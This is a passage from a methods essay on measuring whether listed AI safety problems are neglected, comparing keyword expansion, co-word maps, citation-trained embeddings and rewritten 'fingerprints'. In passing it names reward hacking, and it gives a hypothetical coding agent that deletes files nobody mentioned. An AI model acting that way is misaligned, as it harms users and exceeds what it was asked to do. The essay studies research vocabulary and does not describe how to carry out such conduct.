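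These are different problems, because a model can fail to do what a user wants when it doesn't know how, and that failure is little evidence of whether anyone could trust it with power. The earlier problem also raises the question of how people could tell they had succeeded, which the essay calls the "assurance problem" and treats as separate and possibly harder. A paper's method for raising users' ratings of a chatbot may make the chatbot more helpful without making progress on the assurance problem.

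The term "alignment" is also ambiguous about whose goals matter. *AI alignment is a dangerously overloaded term* separates "aimability", the ability to point an AI system at a chosen goal, from "goalcraft", the choice of that goal. Its author ran informal Twitter polls in which respondents split fairly evenly between definitions of alignment. Such polls are weak evidence about researchers in general, but they are a reason not to assume that two papers on alignment share a subject.

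If a listed problem is how to tell whether a powerful system is trustworthy, much of the work on getting models to follow instructions shares only its topic. But a new method for checking what a model is trying to do could be follow-up work, even if the paper describing it doesn't use the word "alignment".

### Four kinds of false match

Some false matches occur because a word has an unrelated meaning in another field, as in drug side effects or sequence alignment. Restricting the search to computer science removes most of these, but it doesn't help when both meanings belong to that field. For example, Ray and colleagues report that some reinforcement learning researchers call a learning process unsafe if the agent's reward falls along the way. Under this definition, an agent could be "safe" because its game score never dropped, even if it damaged everything around it. Ray and colleagues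 criticize this usage for confusing performance with safety.

Broadened terms are harder to judge because the new use keeps part of the old meaning. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) applies "safe exploration" to companies that test self-driving cars on public roads, such as Uber, whose test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. It also extends "side effects" to the poorly paid work of labeling data and to the climate harm from computing. These harms arise from producing the model, whereas the 2016 problem concerned what an agent does to its environment while it pursues a goal.

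A broadened term can also lead an analyst to count work under the wrong problem. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) applies the term "reward hacking" to a system that learned to detect pneumonia partly by recognizing which hospital a scan came from, and that performed much worse on unfamiliar scans. In the 2016 list, failure on data unlike the training data falls under distributional shift. An analyst who followed Rogero's label would count the work under reward hacking, though it is at least as relevant to distributional shift.

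Sometimes authors adopt a popular term as a label for work they would have done anyway. Researchers might teach a language model more French and call this alignment because users want correct translations. The label fits the loose definition of alignment as getting models to do what people want, but the work addresses a gap in the model's knowledge, and its results would be the same if the paper were titled "Better French Translation".

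Shared methods produce false matches that are hard to spot from the text. A trading program might penalize variation in its returns to give investors a steadier income, while a robot might use the same penalty to avoid rare accidents. The equations could be identical, so a reader has to find out what counts as a bad outcome in each paper and whether one paper's results would help with the other's problem.

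### How strict the criterion should be

Under a narrow criterion, a paper counts as follow-up only if it keeps the assumptions that made the listed problem hard. A broad criterion also counts special cases, new settings and partial answers. Readers who agree on all four parts of a paper can still disagree about whether it counts, because they use different criteria.

The main argument for a narrow criterion is that a field can keep using a problem's name without addressing what makes it hard. If designers of safe exploration methods always supply the list of dangers, a thousand papers could leave unlisted dangers as neglected as they were in 2016. A broad count would make the problem look well studied. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* similarly says that loose uses of "alignment" tend to make the state of AI safety look better than it is.

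Applied strictly, however, the narrow criterion would make almost every problem look neglected. The systems in the 2016 examples were mostly robots and agents in games, while much current research concerns language models, so requiring the same system would exclude nearly everything recent. The problem would be even worse for lists that concern future systems, such as MIRI's 2016 agenda.

Defenders of a broad criterion can also point to the 2016 list. Amodei and colleagues suggested studying side effects first in a toy environment where an agent moves a block past many vases. For safe exploration, they described methods that keep a separate safety function within limits, and called adapting such approaches to newer systems a promising area of research. A criterion that excluded toy problems and constraints would exclude work that they proposed.

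Raji and Dobbe give a reason to go further. In the Uber case, managers could review how the car's operators behaved but rarely did, and US accident investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". If the aim of a list is to prevent accidents, research on supervising test drivers may matter as much as a better learning algorithm. But it is hard to know where to stop, because almost any research on management could prevent some accident, and a criterion that admits all of it can't be used to find neglected problems.

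The choice of criterion determines whether safe exploration counts as neglected. Four works illustrate this, though they were chosen as examples and not found by a systematic search. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of simple test environments, includes one in which the agent receives a reading of its distance from dangerous water. Ray and colleagues give the agent cost functions, *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* gives it a signal for each failure, and *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* gives it a safety constraint. A broad criterion counts all four as follow-up because they try to limit harm during learning. A narrow criterion counts none, because each agent receives information that the hard version of the problem withholds. If a problem needs at least three follow-up works to count as active, safe exploration is active under the broad criterion and neglected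 under the narrow one.

In this example, the broad criterion suits the problem as a whole better, since the 2016 list explicitly invited work with constraints. But the narrow criterion identifies a real gap. An analyst can keep both findings by splitting safe exploration into two listed problems, one for dangers that designers can specify and one for dangers they can't. Based on these four works, only the second would be neglected. Because the split changes the neglect rate, the analyst should make it before counting any papers. Otherwise, the analyst could easily choose, even unintentionally, whichever division gives the expected result.

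## Searching by expanded keywords and by words that occur together

After dividing a list into problems and choosing a criterion, the analyst has to find the follow-up work that citation tracing misses. Keyword expansion does this by adding later authors' terms to the search. Co-word analysis, which maps a literature by tracking which terms occur in the same documents, can suggest terms the analyst wouldn't have thought of. Both methods need a connection between the old vocabulary and the new, such as a paper that uses both names for a problem or a set of words that occurs with each name.

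### Keyword expansion as a loop

The first search uses the list's own terms. For the side-effects problem, the analyst might search for "side effects" together with "reinforcement learning", which excludes most papers on drugs. The analyst reads the results, keeps the papers that address the problem, and notes any other terms for it in those papers. The next search includes those terms, and the analyst repeats the process until new terms turn up no new papers on the problem.

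| Round | Terms added | New candidate matches | New true matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "side effects" | 120 | 18 |
| 2 | "low impact", "reversibility" | 60 | 7 |
| 3 | "collateral damage" | 45 | 1 |
| 4 | "unintended consequences" | 300 | 0 |

The analyst reads 525 papers to find 26 matches. Searching for the list's own term alone would have found 18 of them, with about seven papers read for each match. In the third round, the analyst reads 45 papers to find one match.

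*Knowledge Discovery Through Co-Word Analysis* (He, 1999) describes a similar but automated loop called simulated nucleation. A program starts with a small core of relevant documents, finds phrases that appear often in them or near important words, and searches again with those phrases. It stops when additional terms bring in relatively few new documents. For measuring neglect, a better stopping rule would count only new true matches, because a phrase as broad as "unintended consequences" will bring in new documents at any stage.

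A round without new matches doesn't prove that the search is complete. The loop moves from paper to paper through shared terms, and in the example it reaches "collateral damage" only because a paper from the second round uses the phrase. If none did, the loop would miss the warehouse engineers' paper on "collateral damage in task planning" however many rounds the analyst ran. The obvious precaution is to start a second loop from the vocabulary of another field, such as robotics.

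### Letting a program choose the terms

Reading papers to find their terms is slow, and the result depends on the reader. Grames (2020), in *10th Anniversary Volume 10*, looks back on a 2019 paper that introduced an automated approach for systematic reviews, which try to gather all the evidence on a question through a documented search. The approach is available as the program litsearchr.

The program litsearchr, which Grames and Stillman describe in *Introduction to litsearchr*, extracts possible keywords from a sample of titles and abstracts and adds the keywords that authors and databases have assigned. It then builds a network of these terms. According to Carpentries Incubator's *Search term selection with litsearchr*, the program links two terms if both appear in the title, abstract or keywords of the same article, and it treats terms with many links as important. A person reviews the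 suggested terms and groups them by concept. The program then writes a search that requires at least one term from each group.

Grames says in UConn Today's *Time-Saving Software in an Age of Ever-Expanding Data* that developing a search now takes 90% less time. In tests on environmental reviews, the automated searches performed as well as the published ones and found some relevant articles that repeats of the original searches missed.

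Those results may not carry over to the study of neglect. A name that only a few authors used has few links, so a program that keeps the best-connected terms will tend to drop it. This matters little in a review of woodpecker habitats, but an analyst looking for abandoned names needs those terms. Running the program separately on papers from each period would help, because an old name would then be ranked only against other terms from its time. The analyst could also read the terms just below the cutoff.

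### Measuring what a keyword search misses

One way to estimate the recall of a keyword search is to compare it with a search that doesn't depend on words, such as chasing references. If reference chasing finds 60 true follow-up works and the keyword search independently finds 45 of them, the estimated recall is 45 ÷ 60, or 75%. The estimate will be too high if the two searches tend to miss the same papers, as they probably do with papers that few people cite and that use unusual terms.

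Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh ran both kinds of search for their review, but they give only the totals after removing duplicates, and this calculation needs the duplicates. Their search terms show where a keyword search for AI safety can fail. A paper had to mention artificial intelligence or machine learning in its title, abstract or author keywords, along with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". An abstract about agents that exploit flaws in their reward would fail this test if it used none of those three stems.

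The search also required a word for some stage of a system's life. One of the printed options is "decomission*", which wouldn't match the correct spelling, "decommission". The error probably excluded few papers, because the alternatives included "system" and "model*", which appear in most abstracts on machine learning. In a narrower search, the same misspelling could exclude a whole topic.

The choice of database can matter more than the choice of words. In *When AI Classifies*, Cheng and Schintler (2026) looked for research on artificial intelligence within public administration by applying one set of AI terms in five ways in two databases, Web of Science and OpenAlex. Searching titles, abstracts and author keywords in Web of Science returned 959 publications, while searching titles and abstracts in OpenAlex returned 204. Three searches of terms assigned by the databases returned between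 133 and 494.

The results barely overlapped. Among publications with a digital identifier, the largest Web of Science set shared only two with the set from OpenAlex's assigned concepts. The median publication year was 2024 for the Web of Science searches and 2011 or 2012 for the searches of OpenAlex's assigned terms. A reader would infer a recent surge of interest from the Web of Science results, but steady work since 1980 from the OpenAlex results.

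Part of the gap comes from the databases' different definitions of public administration, and only 57.1% of the publications in the OpenAlex concept set had an identifier to compare. The study also isn't about AI safety, but its results are a good reason to run every search in at least two databases before calling a problem neglected.

One of the smaller sets came from searching the terms that Web of Science generates for a paper from the works it cites. This search found about 125 publications with identifiers, 79 of which were also in the author-based set. The other 46 or so cited works on AI but did not match the AI terms in their own titles, abstracts or keywords. Some are probably irrelevant, but this kind of search can find papers whose authors have stopped using the vocabulary of the works they build on.

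### Keywords taken from surveys

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used keywords to study how separately AI safety and ethics researchers work. To find the relevant papers among 102,329 from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, they drew 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords from the section headings and introductions of surveys of the two fields. A language model then read the title and abstract of each paper that matched at least one keyword and decided whether its main topic was AI safety or AI ethics.

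The keywords reduced the collection to 11,831 papers, and the language model then reduced it to 6,442. The share the model kept varied widely between conferences.

| Source of papers | All papers | Matched a keyword | Kept by the model | Share of matches kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACL Anthology (language processing) | 52,604 | 6,174 | 2,156 | 35% |
| NeurIPS | 15,407 | 1,970 | 1,038 | 53% |
| ICML | 7,979 | 449 | 406 | 90% |
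| ICLR | 10,599 | 613 | 602 | 98% |
| All 12 conferences | 102,329 | 11,831 | 6,442 | 54% |

If the model's judgments were right, the same keywords had a precision of 35% in one literature and 98% in another. The safety list includes "testing", "validation" and "honesty", which also have ordinary uses unrelated to AI safety. So an analyst who checks a search's precision at one conference can't assume it will be the same at another.

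Roytburg and Miller tested the keywords on 225 papers with known labels: 75 on safety, 75 on ethics and 75 unrelated papers from NeurIPS. The safety keywords matched 68 of the 75 safety papers (90.67%), and the ethics keywords matched 60 of the 75 ethics papers (80%). The false positive rates, the share of papers that matched a list they shouldn't have, were 41.3% for safety and 56% for ethics.

These false positive rates are hard to reconcile with the main search. Only about 13% of all NeurIPS papers matched any keyword, so the rate among unrelated NeurIPS papers can't be much higher than that. The test's rates may be higher because it counted ethics papers with safety keywords, and safety papers with ethics keywords, as errors. If so, the keywords were better at excluding unrelated work than the rates suggest, and worse at telling the two fields apart.

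The recall of 90.67% has a more serious limitation, because the safety and ethics papers in the test came from the same surveys as the keywords and all dated from 2020 or later. The test therefore measured how well the surveys' vocabulary finds papers that the surveys cite. A survey written in 2024 will mostly use names current in 2024. A name that researchers dropped in 2018 may be missing from the headings, the keywords and the test papers, in which case the measured recall would stay the same however much work using that name the search missed.

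The language model couldn't correct this, since it received only papers that had matched a keyword. Roytburg and Miller sampled 120 of its decisions, and it agreed with one human annotator on 109 and with the other on 113. This is good evidence that the model could remove false matches by the standard they gave it, but it isn't evidence about the papers that the keywords missed.

Roytburg and Miller chose safety surveys that cover the five problems *Concrete Problems* listed in 2016. But the printed version of their keyword list, which has 81 safety terms instead of 114, contains "reward hacking", "scalable oversight" and "distributional shift" but neither "side effects" nor "safe exploration". A paper on either of the missing problems could be included only if it matched some other term, such as "AI safety". This matters little for comparing safety with ethics. But if someone used the printed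 list to count papers on each problem, the choice of keywords alone would make two of the five look neglected.

To avoid this, an analyst can take keywords from surveys from several periods, including old ones, and from the list's own references. The test papers should come from another source, such as two-step citation tracing, which can find a paper whatever its authors call the problem.

The study is also relevant to where to look for unfamiliar terms. Among authors with at least two papers in the collection, 83.1% of co-authorship links stayed within one community. This is weaker evidence of separation than it seems, because part of the figure follows from how authors were labelled. Authors counted as purely safety or purely ethics researchers only if all their papers matched that field's keywords alone, so a purely safety researcher and a purely ethics researcher could never have written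 a paper together. However, Roytburg and Miller also found that paths through shared co-authors were longer between the communities than within them.

Two groups that seldom write together can easily develop different names for related concerns. Roytburg and Miller pair "scalable oversight" in safety with "accountability" in ethics because both involve reliable human supervision of complex systems. Their ethics keywords also include "human-in-the-loop" and "meaningful human control". A search for follow-up work on scalable oversight should include all of these terms, although many papers on accountability are about legal responsibility and would be false matches. The 609 papers that matched keywords from both lists are a good place to start reading, because their authors use terms from both fields.

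### Measuring how closely two terms are linked

Co-word analysis uses the same kind of data as litsearchr: a record of which terms appear in which documents. Researchers in France developed it in the 1980s to map the structure of scientific fields without relying on a few experts' opinions. As He explains, it assumes that authors choose technical terms carefully, that two terms in the same article reflect a connection the author sees between them, and that a connection many authors make is significant for the field. The first assumption is doubtful in AI safety, where some authors use "alignment" because it is a popular label.

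A common measure of the link between two terms is the equivalence index, which Polanco (2005), in *Co-word Analysis Revisited*, writes as:

*E*ᵢⱼ = *c*ᵢⱼ² ÷ (*c*ᵢ × *c*ⱼ)

Here *c*ᵢ and *c*ⱼ are the numbers of papers that contain each term, and *c*ᵢⱼ is the number that contain both. If "side effects" appears in 40 papers, "penalty" in 50, and both together in 20, the index is 20² ÷ (40 × 50) = 400 ÷ 2,000 = 0.2. The index is also the product of two shares. Half of the papers with "side effects" contain "penalty" (20 ÷ 40), and two fifths of the papers with "penalty" contain "side effects" (20 ÷ 50), which gives 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The index is 0 if no paper contains both terms and 1 if every paper that contains one also contains the other.

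An index of 0.2 can mean different things depending on how common the terms are. If the collection has 1,000 papers, chance alone would put the two terms together in 40 × 50 ÷ 1,000 = 2 papers, so 20 is ten times the expected number. Two general words, such as "agent" and "model", might appear in 400 and 500 of the 1,000 papers and together in 200. Their index is also 0.2, but chance would produce 200 shared papers, so the words have no special connection.

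*How to Normalize Co-Occurrence Data?* (Van Eck and Waltman, 2009) found that the cosine, a popular measure whose square is the equivalence index, is unsuitable for correcting for how common terms are. It recommends the association strength, *c*ᵢⱼ ÷ (*c*ᵢ × *c*ⱼ), which is proportional to the ratio of observed to expected shared papers. In the example, the association strength is 0.01 for the first pair and 0.001 for the second, a tenfold difference that the equivalence index does not show. The association strength is better for tracing a little-used name, although a rare term can get a high value from one or two papers.

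To draw a map, an analyst groups terms that have strong links. In one method that He describes, a program starts with the strongest link, adds terms in order of link strength until the group has ten words, and then begins another group. The analyst can calculate each group's density (the strength of the links inside it) and centrality (the strength of its links to other groups). Groups with high centrality and low density appear to be underdeveloped subjects that could matter to the whole field.

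Such a map is unreliable as a direct measure of neglect because a change of name can make an active subject look weak. Suppose that 40 papers use one name for a problem, and all of them also contain a term that appears in 50 papers. The equivalence index is 40² ÷ (40 × 50) = 0.8. If half of those 40 papers used a new name instead, each name would have an index of only 20² ÷ (20 × 50) = 0.4 with the same term, even though the amount of research would be the same.

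### A term map of AI safety

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh made a map of this kind from the titles and abstracts of the 383 papers in their review, using the program VOSviewer. The terms form four clusters. The largest contains words about people, health, society, trust, accountability and safety assurance. The second covers safe reinforcement learning, mainly the control of agents under constraints in uncertain environments. The third covers supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples, and its robustness to noise and outliers. The fourth covers adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to make a model fail, and defenses against them.

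The map is a useful guide to the vocabulary of mostly peer-reviewed safety research up to November 2023. An analyst looking for work on safe exploration could search for the terms near "safe reinforcement learning" on the map, and would quickly find the terms about constraints that later authors adopted.

The map is much less useful for identifying neglected problems. A term had to appear in at least 10 of the 383 papers to be included, so the map would omit a problem with nine papers under one name, just as it would omit a problem with none. It would also omit a problem with 18 papers if half used one name and half used another.

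The search terms shaped the result too. When Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh separately classified the same papers by type of risk, noise and outliers formed the largest group and undesirable behavior the smallest. The example papers for undesirable behavior concern agents that accept correction and agents that can modify their own code. Every paper from the database search had to contain "safe", "robust" or "align" in some form. Statisticians and engineers routinely call methods that tolerate noise "robust", but an author writing about a self-modifying agent may not need any of the three words. The ranking could therefore reflect the choice of search terms as much as the amount of research on each type of risk.

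While reading each paper in full, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also added their own keywords to the authors' by hand and gradually merged and refined the set, which a map of abstracts can't do. Two papers that describe the same problem in different words can then share an added keyword. They acknowledge that this introduces some bias from the readers, but the bias is worth accepting when the aim is to find renamed problems. A co-word analysis of the added keywords could reveal links that don't show up in the authors' own words.

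### Finding a new name by its neighbors

Any measure that depends on two terms appearing in the same paper fails once a renaming is complete. After everyone has moved from "low impact" to "side effects", hardly any paper uses both. If the old name appears in 30 papers, the new one in 60, and both in only 2, the equivalence index is 2² ÷ (30 × 60), or about 0.002, so two names for the same problem would look almost unrelated.

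Maps of aquaculture research from 1979 and 1981 show how quickly a term can disappear. The 1979 map included *Salmo gairdneri*, a species of trout, as a frequent linking term. By 1981, "salmonidae", the name of its family, had replaced it. To someone who followed only the species name, interest in the trout would have seemed to collapse within two years. The words on these maps came from database staff who indexed the papers, so the change may reflect a new indexing habit more than any change among researchers.

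The few papers that contain both the old and new names are valuable because an author who adopts a new term may explain once, probably in the introduction, what others used to call the problem. Searching full texts for the old name near a phrase such as "also known as" could find that sentence, but searching abstracts would probably miss it. One researcher notes that full text preserves rare but important phrases. Searching full text also produces accidental pairs, because two terms in a long paper may be unrelated. One system therefore counts a pair only if the terms occur within about 50 words of each other.

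If no paper contains both names, the analyst can compare the words that occur with each name. Van Eck and Waltman distinguish direct measures, which use the number of documents two terms share, from indirect measures, which compare the terms' co-occurrence profiles. A profile lists how often a term occurs with every other term. For a renamed problem, the analyst should compare the old name's profile in the early years with the profiles of possible new names in the later years. The following example uses invented counts to show the calculation.

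| Neighboring term | "Low impact", early years | "Side effects", later years | "Scalable oversight", later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| penalty | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| reversibility | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| toy environment | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| human feedback | 0 | 0 | 7 |

If *a*ₖ and *b*ₖ are the counts for neighbor *k* in two profiles, their cosine similarity is:

similarity = Σ *a*ₖ*b*ₖ ÷ (√Σ *a*ₖ² × √Σ *b*ₖ²)

For "low impact" and "side effects", this is (8 × 12 + 4 × 4 + 1 × 3 + 0 × 0) ÷ (9 × 13) = 115 ÷ 117, or about 0.98. For "low impact" and "scalable oversight", it is 19 ÷ (9 × 10), or about 0.21. The analyst would therefore search for "side effects" first. In practice, a program would compare the old name with every frequent term of the later period, and a person would check the closest matches. The analyst should first remove general words such as "model" and "data" because they appear near almost every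 term.

Comparing whole groups of terms is a simpler version of the same idea. One similarity index divides twice the number of shared terms by the total number of terms in the two groups. If a group of ten terms loses "low impact" and gains "side effects" but otherwise stays the same, the index is 2 × 9 ÷ 20 = 0.9, so the group is still recognizable even though its most important term is gone. One study of research on acid rain and similar pollution used related measures to follow themes from one period to the next, and concluded that several were fairly stable.

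AI safety may be a harder case, since the words that occur with a problem's name can change along with the name. Much early work on side effects used simple simulated worlds, while a recent paper on the same failure might concern a coding agent that deletes files nobody mentioned. "Repository" and "permission" would replace "vase" and "gridworld", and the similarity between the old and new contexts could fall to almost nothing. Comparing overlapping periods of two or three years would reduce the change in vocabulary from one period to the next, but leave fewer papers in each. Three papers in a decade are too few to establish reliably which words occur with a problem's name in any period, so the method is weakest for the problems most likely to be neglected.

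Searching by words that occur together can also suggest the wrong term. Papers on maximizing empowerment and papers on penalizing it use many of the same words together but have opposite aims. Such overlap is a reason to read the papers, but isn't enough to count them as follow-up.

### Whether words can map a changing science

In *Why Words and Co-words Cannot Map the Development of the Sciences*, Leydesdorff (1997) made the more basic objection that measuring change requires a fixed reference point. If words change in both meaning and how they link to other words, a difference between two maps could come from either, and an analyst can't tell which from the maps alone.

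Leydesdorff tested the stability of words on 18 biochemistry articles about the slime mold *Dictyostelium discoideum*. Excluding rare and very common words, the articles contained 1,287 different words. He used factor analysis, a statistical method, to sort the words in each article by how they were distributed across its sections. In 17 of the 18 articles, the words fell clearly into three kinds, which were theoretical, methodological and observational. In one article, "increase" was grouped with the observational words because it described measured results, while "decrease" was grouped with the theoretical words because it described inferences.

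The pattern did not hold when Leydesdorff compared the articles. Of the 95 words beginning with "A", 39 (41%) changed from one kind to another in at least one article, including terms as central to the subject as "aggregation" and "ATP". Methodological words were the most stable, with a significant correlation in 75.6% of the comparisons between pairs of articles, compared with only 17.6% for theoretical words. If words are this unstable in a handful of articles from one specialty in a single decade, they are unlikely to be stable across a whole field.

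The experiment is good evidence that words change their role, but weaker evidence that they change their meaning. ATP is the same molecule whether an article mentions it in the methods or in the discussion, so a search for work on ATP would find both articles, and both would be relevant. The words that cause problems in AI safety have changed more deeply. For example, a map that treats the two main uses of "alignment" as one term would show one growing subject where there are at least two.

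Jean-Pierre Courtial, one of the developers of co-word analysis, answered in *Comments on Leydesdorff's article* (1998). In He's summary, Courtial argued that co-word analysis uses words as indicators of links between texts, not for their meaning. For Courtial, it mattered that a word connects with one term in one case and with another term elsewhere, whatever its definition. Leydesdorff replied that such links can't justify conclusions about a subject's strategic position in a field.

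Courtial's defense holds when an analyst uses the maps to find candidate matches. If "side effects" now appears with the words that used to appear with "low impact", that is a useful clue even if neither term has a fixed meaning, because someone will read the papers before counting them. Leydesdorff's objection applies whenever an analyst calculates a neglect rate from the map itself. A cluster could shrink because researchers lost interest, because they changed their words, or because the old words came to mean something else.

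A later method tries to determine the meaning of words from their context. Heimeriks et al. (2005) count combinations of a title word and a cited reference instead of pairs of words. "Side effects" in a paper that cites work on reinforcement learning is then counted separately from "side effects" in a paper that cites drug trials. They tested the method on information science and judged the resulting maps adequate. For AI safety, it should separate many papers that match only because they share a word, and it could distinguish the two uses of "alignment" if the papers using them cite different work. But it would also separate papers on a rediscovered problem from papers on the original if the two groups cite different literatures.

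## Searching by meaning with text embeddings

Text embeddings make a search less dependent on shared vocabulary. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model assigns to a text, and the model learns to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. An embedding search could in principle connect the warehouse engineers' paper on "collateral damage" to the side-effects problem in *Concrete Problems* even if the two had no distinctive word in common. Whether it does depends on the analyst's search text and on how the model learned what counts as similar.

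### The search, step by step

The analyst writes a short statement of the listed problem, and the embedding model turns it into a list of numbers, or vector, *q*. The model also produces a vector *d* for the title and abstract of each later paper. A program then compares *q* with every *d* using cosine similarity, the same measure that compared co-occurrence profiles:

similarity = (*q* · *d*) ÷ (‖*q*‖ × ‖*d*‖)

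The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries. The bottom is the product of their lengths, and dividing by it makes the similarity depend only on their directions. Real vectors have hundreds of entries, but the calculation is the same with two. If *q* is (3, 4), an abstract with the vector (6, 8) points the same way and has a similarity of 50 ÷ 50 = 1. An abstract at (4, 3) has a similarity of 24 ÷ 25 = 0.96, and one at (4, −3) has a similarity of 0.

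The program ranks the papers by similarity, and the analyst judges each one down to some cut-off. Unlike a keyword match, a high rank doesn't show why a paper was selected, because the individual numbers in an embedding have no readable meaning. The search can also miss a paper that discusses the listed problem only in a later chapter, since most models for scientific papers take only the title and abstract as input.

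### Searching with a description instead of a name

A problem's name can change over time, so a search for its current name can miss earlier work. *HistoRAG* (2026) measured this effect in an embedding search of 102,189 articles that the West German magazine *Der Spiegel* published from 1950 to 1979. Early articles called a computer an "Elektronenhirn" (electronic brain), while those from the 1970s used "Computer" or "EDV" (electronic data processing). The 50 passages closest to the 1970s terms included none from the 1950s. With 1950s terms, 48% of the passages came from the 1950s, twice that decade's share of the collection.

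A single query containing the names from all three decades returned passages from each decade roughly in proportion to its share of the collection. But only 4.2% of the passages came from 1950 to 1954, years that make up 10.9% of the collection. An analyst who already knew every name for a problem would also need embeddings less.

Searching with a description of a failure can work better than searching by name, because a failure usually outlasts its name. When *HistoRAG* searched readers' letters with a description of public hopes and fears about computers and automation, it found 26 highly relevant letters that contained none of the computer terms on its keyword list. Many of the letters it found used words such as "Rationalisierung" (rationalization) instead. This evidence is only suggestive, because the letter search also drew equally from each decade and the search by name did not. A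 description also avoids the ambiguity of a name such as "side effects".

### Models trained on citations

Several widely used embedding models for scientific papers learned what counts as similar from citations. Cohan, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *SPECTER*, trained a model of that name on about 684,000 groups of three papers. Each group has a query paper *Q*, a paper *P*⁺ that it cites and a paper *P*⁻ that it doesn't cite. Training reduces the following quantity, where *D* is the distance between two vectors:

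loss = max(*D*(*Q*, *P*⁺) − *D*(*Q*, *P*⁻) + 1, 0)

If the cited paper is at distance 2 and the uncited one at distance 5, the loss is 0 and nothing changes. If the uncited paper is at distance 2.5, the loss is 0.5, and training pulls the cited paper closer and pushes the uncited one away.

This training makes SPECTER poorly suited to finding follow-up work that doesn't cite the list. Two in five of the uncited papers in its training were deliberately hard cases, which the query paper didn't cite but one of its references did. If a 2018 paper on side effects cites a survey instead of *Concrete Problems*, and the survey cites *Concrete Problems*, then *Concrete Problems* can serve as a negative example for that paper, and training will push their embeddings apart.

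SPECTER's successor, SPECTER2, learned from more citation data. In *SciRepEval*, Singh, D'Arcy and colleagues (2022) trained its base version on 6.2 million groups of papers from 23 fields, again including hard cases of this kind, and then added other tasks such as search and classification. In *Neighborhood Contrastive Learning for Scientific Document Representations with Citation Embeddings*, Ostendorff, Rethmeier and colleagues (2022) point out that very similar papers may not cite each other and that some citations are made only out of politeness. Their model SciNCL therefore learns from a map of the whole citation network, in which two papers can be neighbors without a direct link. This should help when authors cite a survey instead of the list, but it should help less with rediscovery.

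After training, all three models take only text as input, so they can match two papers even if neither cites the other. Training on citations does harm indirectly, because fields that rarely cite each other also tend to use different words, and the model learns to treat that difference in wording as a difference in subject.

How much this matters depends on the task. *MuninAI* (2026) tested SPECTER on 300 queries from SciFact, a collection of scientific claims. On a 0-to-1 scale of ranking quality, SPECTER scored 0.479 and plain word matching scored 0.652. The best version of SPECTER2 did better than word matching, 38.4 to 33.7, on a different test that involved predicting which papers a given paper cites. But that test measures how well a model finds papers that authors cited, which is of little use in a search for uncited work.

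Citations can reveal independent work on the same question if later authors noticed both papers. Kim and colleagues used their citation-based vectors to find the 18,417 pairs of physics papers from the same year whose later influence was most alike. They then checked the 80 papers with more than 300 citations. Of these, 64 were simultaneous discoveries, including 34 made independently by different researchers. The method doesn't work for papers that nobody has cited.

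### Rewriting papers without the words of their field

Changing the text given to a model can help more than changing the model. Kulikowski (2026), in *Same Problem, Different Field*, looked for papers from different fields that use the same computation under different names. Control engineers, for instance, say "Kalman filter" where pharmacologists say "Bayesian forecasting" and geoscientists say "data assimilation".

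A language model first rewrites each paper as a description of what the paper computes and how. The instructions forbid the model to name the field of application or any standard method, so instead of writing "PageRank", it has to describe the random walk on a network that PageRank uses. In the same response, the model also gives seven short labels, one for the field and six for aspects of the computation, such as the kind of data it works on. Kulikowski calls the description and labels together a "fingerprint".

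The benchmark has 109 papers in 18 families of methods. Some papers were chosen to mislead a search by topic, because they share a field with a family member but use different mathematics. Among the 5,812 pairs of papers from different fields, 210 are true matches. The score is average precision, the mean of the precision values at the positions of the true matches in the ranking. With two true matches, in positions 1 and 4, it would be (1 + 2/4) ÷ 2 = 0.75. A random ranking of the benchmark's pairs would score about 0.04.

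| Text compared | Plain word matching | SPECTER | SPECTER2 | SciNCL | Qwen3 (general-purpose) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 0.222 | 0.095 | 0.182 | 0.149 | 0.226 |
| Rewritten description | 0.513 | 0.300 | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.439 |
| Description and labels | 0.557 | 0.334 | 0.319 | 0.337 | 0.462 |

Rewriting more than doubled the score of plain word matching, which then beat every embedding model. Most of the gain came from the description, and the further gain from the labels could be due to chance. The figure of 0.557 is also uncertain because there are so few papers, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.407 to 0.720.

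Citation training, which groups papers by field, can't fully explain the low scores for abstracts, although Kulikowski blames it for them. SemCSE, a model for scientific text trained on summaries written by a language model, scored only 0.141 on abstracts, slightly below SciNCL. An abstract mostly describes a paper's topic, so any model that represents the abstract faithfully will have trouble finding papers in other fields that use the same computation.

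A separate comparison, in which a different language model did the rewriting, tested the effect of removing the field's words. Describing the computation while keeping those words raised the score for plain word matching from 0.222 to 0.314. Removing them raised it to 0.352, a further gain small enough to be chance. For SPECTER, the model trained on citations, the same steps raised the score from 0.095 to 0.151 and then to 0.255, so removing the field's words clearly helped.

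Another experiment tested whether the fingerprints reflect the computation or merely replace one set of field words with another. A language model wrote two versions of each of ten papers, one changing only the field and the other changing only the computation. The fingerprints' average similarity to the original was 0.72 when only the field changed and 0.46 when only the computation changed. For abstracts, the figures were 0.50 and 0.55. The difference went in the expected direction for eight of the ten papers, which is good evidence for so small a test.

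The labels are a useful filter. Kulikowski took the 1,000 most similar pairs and kept only those that agreed on a minimum number of four main labels.

| Labels that must agree | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 0.87 |
| At least 2 of 4 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| At least 3 of 4 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| All 4 | 0.94 | 0.15 |

Requiring all four labels to agree leaves about 33 pairs, of which 31 are true matches, but misses the other 179 true matches. That would suit someone who wants a short, reliable list. An analyst measuring neglect should choose a setting near the top of the table, because every missed match can make an active problem look abandoned, while a false match only takes time to read.

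The benchmark contains only computations already known to occur in several fields. To see what else the method finds, Kulikowski added 392 unlabeled papers and excluded pairs in which both papers came from the benchmark. Three language models judged pairs from the abstracts, without being told which pairs the method had suggested. By majority vote, they accepted 8 of the 30 highest-ranked pairs as genuine and none of 30 random pairs. All eight ranked in the top 20, but one was doubtful because its two papers, both on stock forecasting, shared a field as much as a computation.

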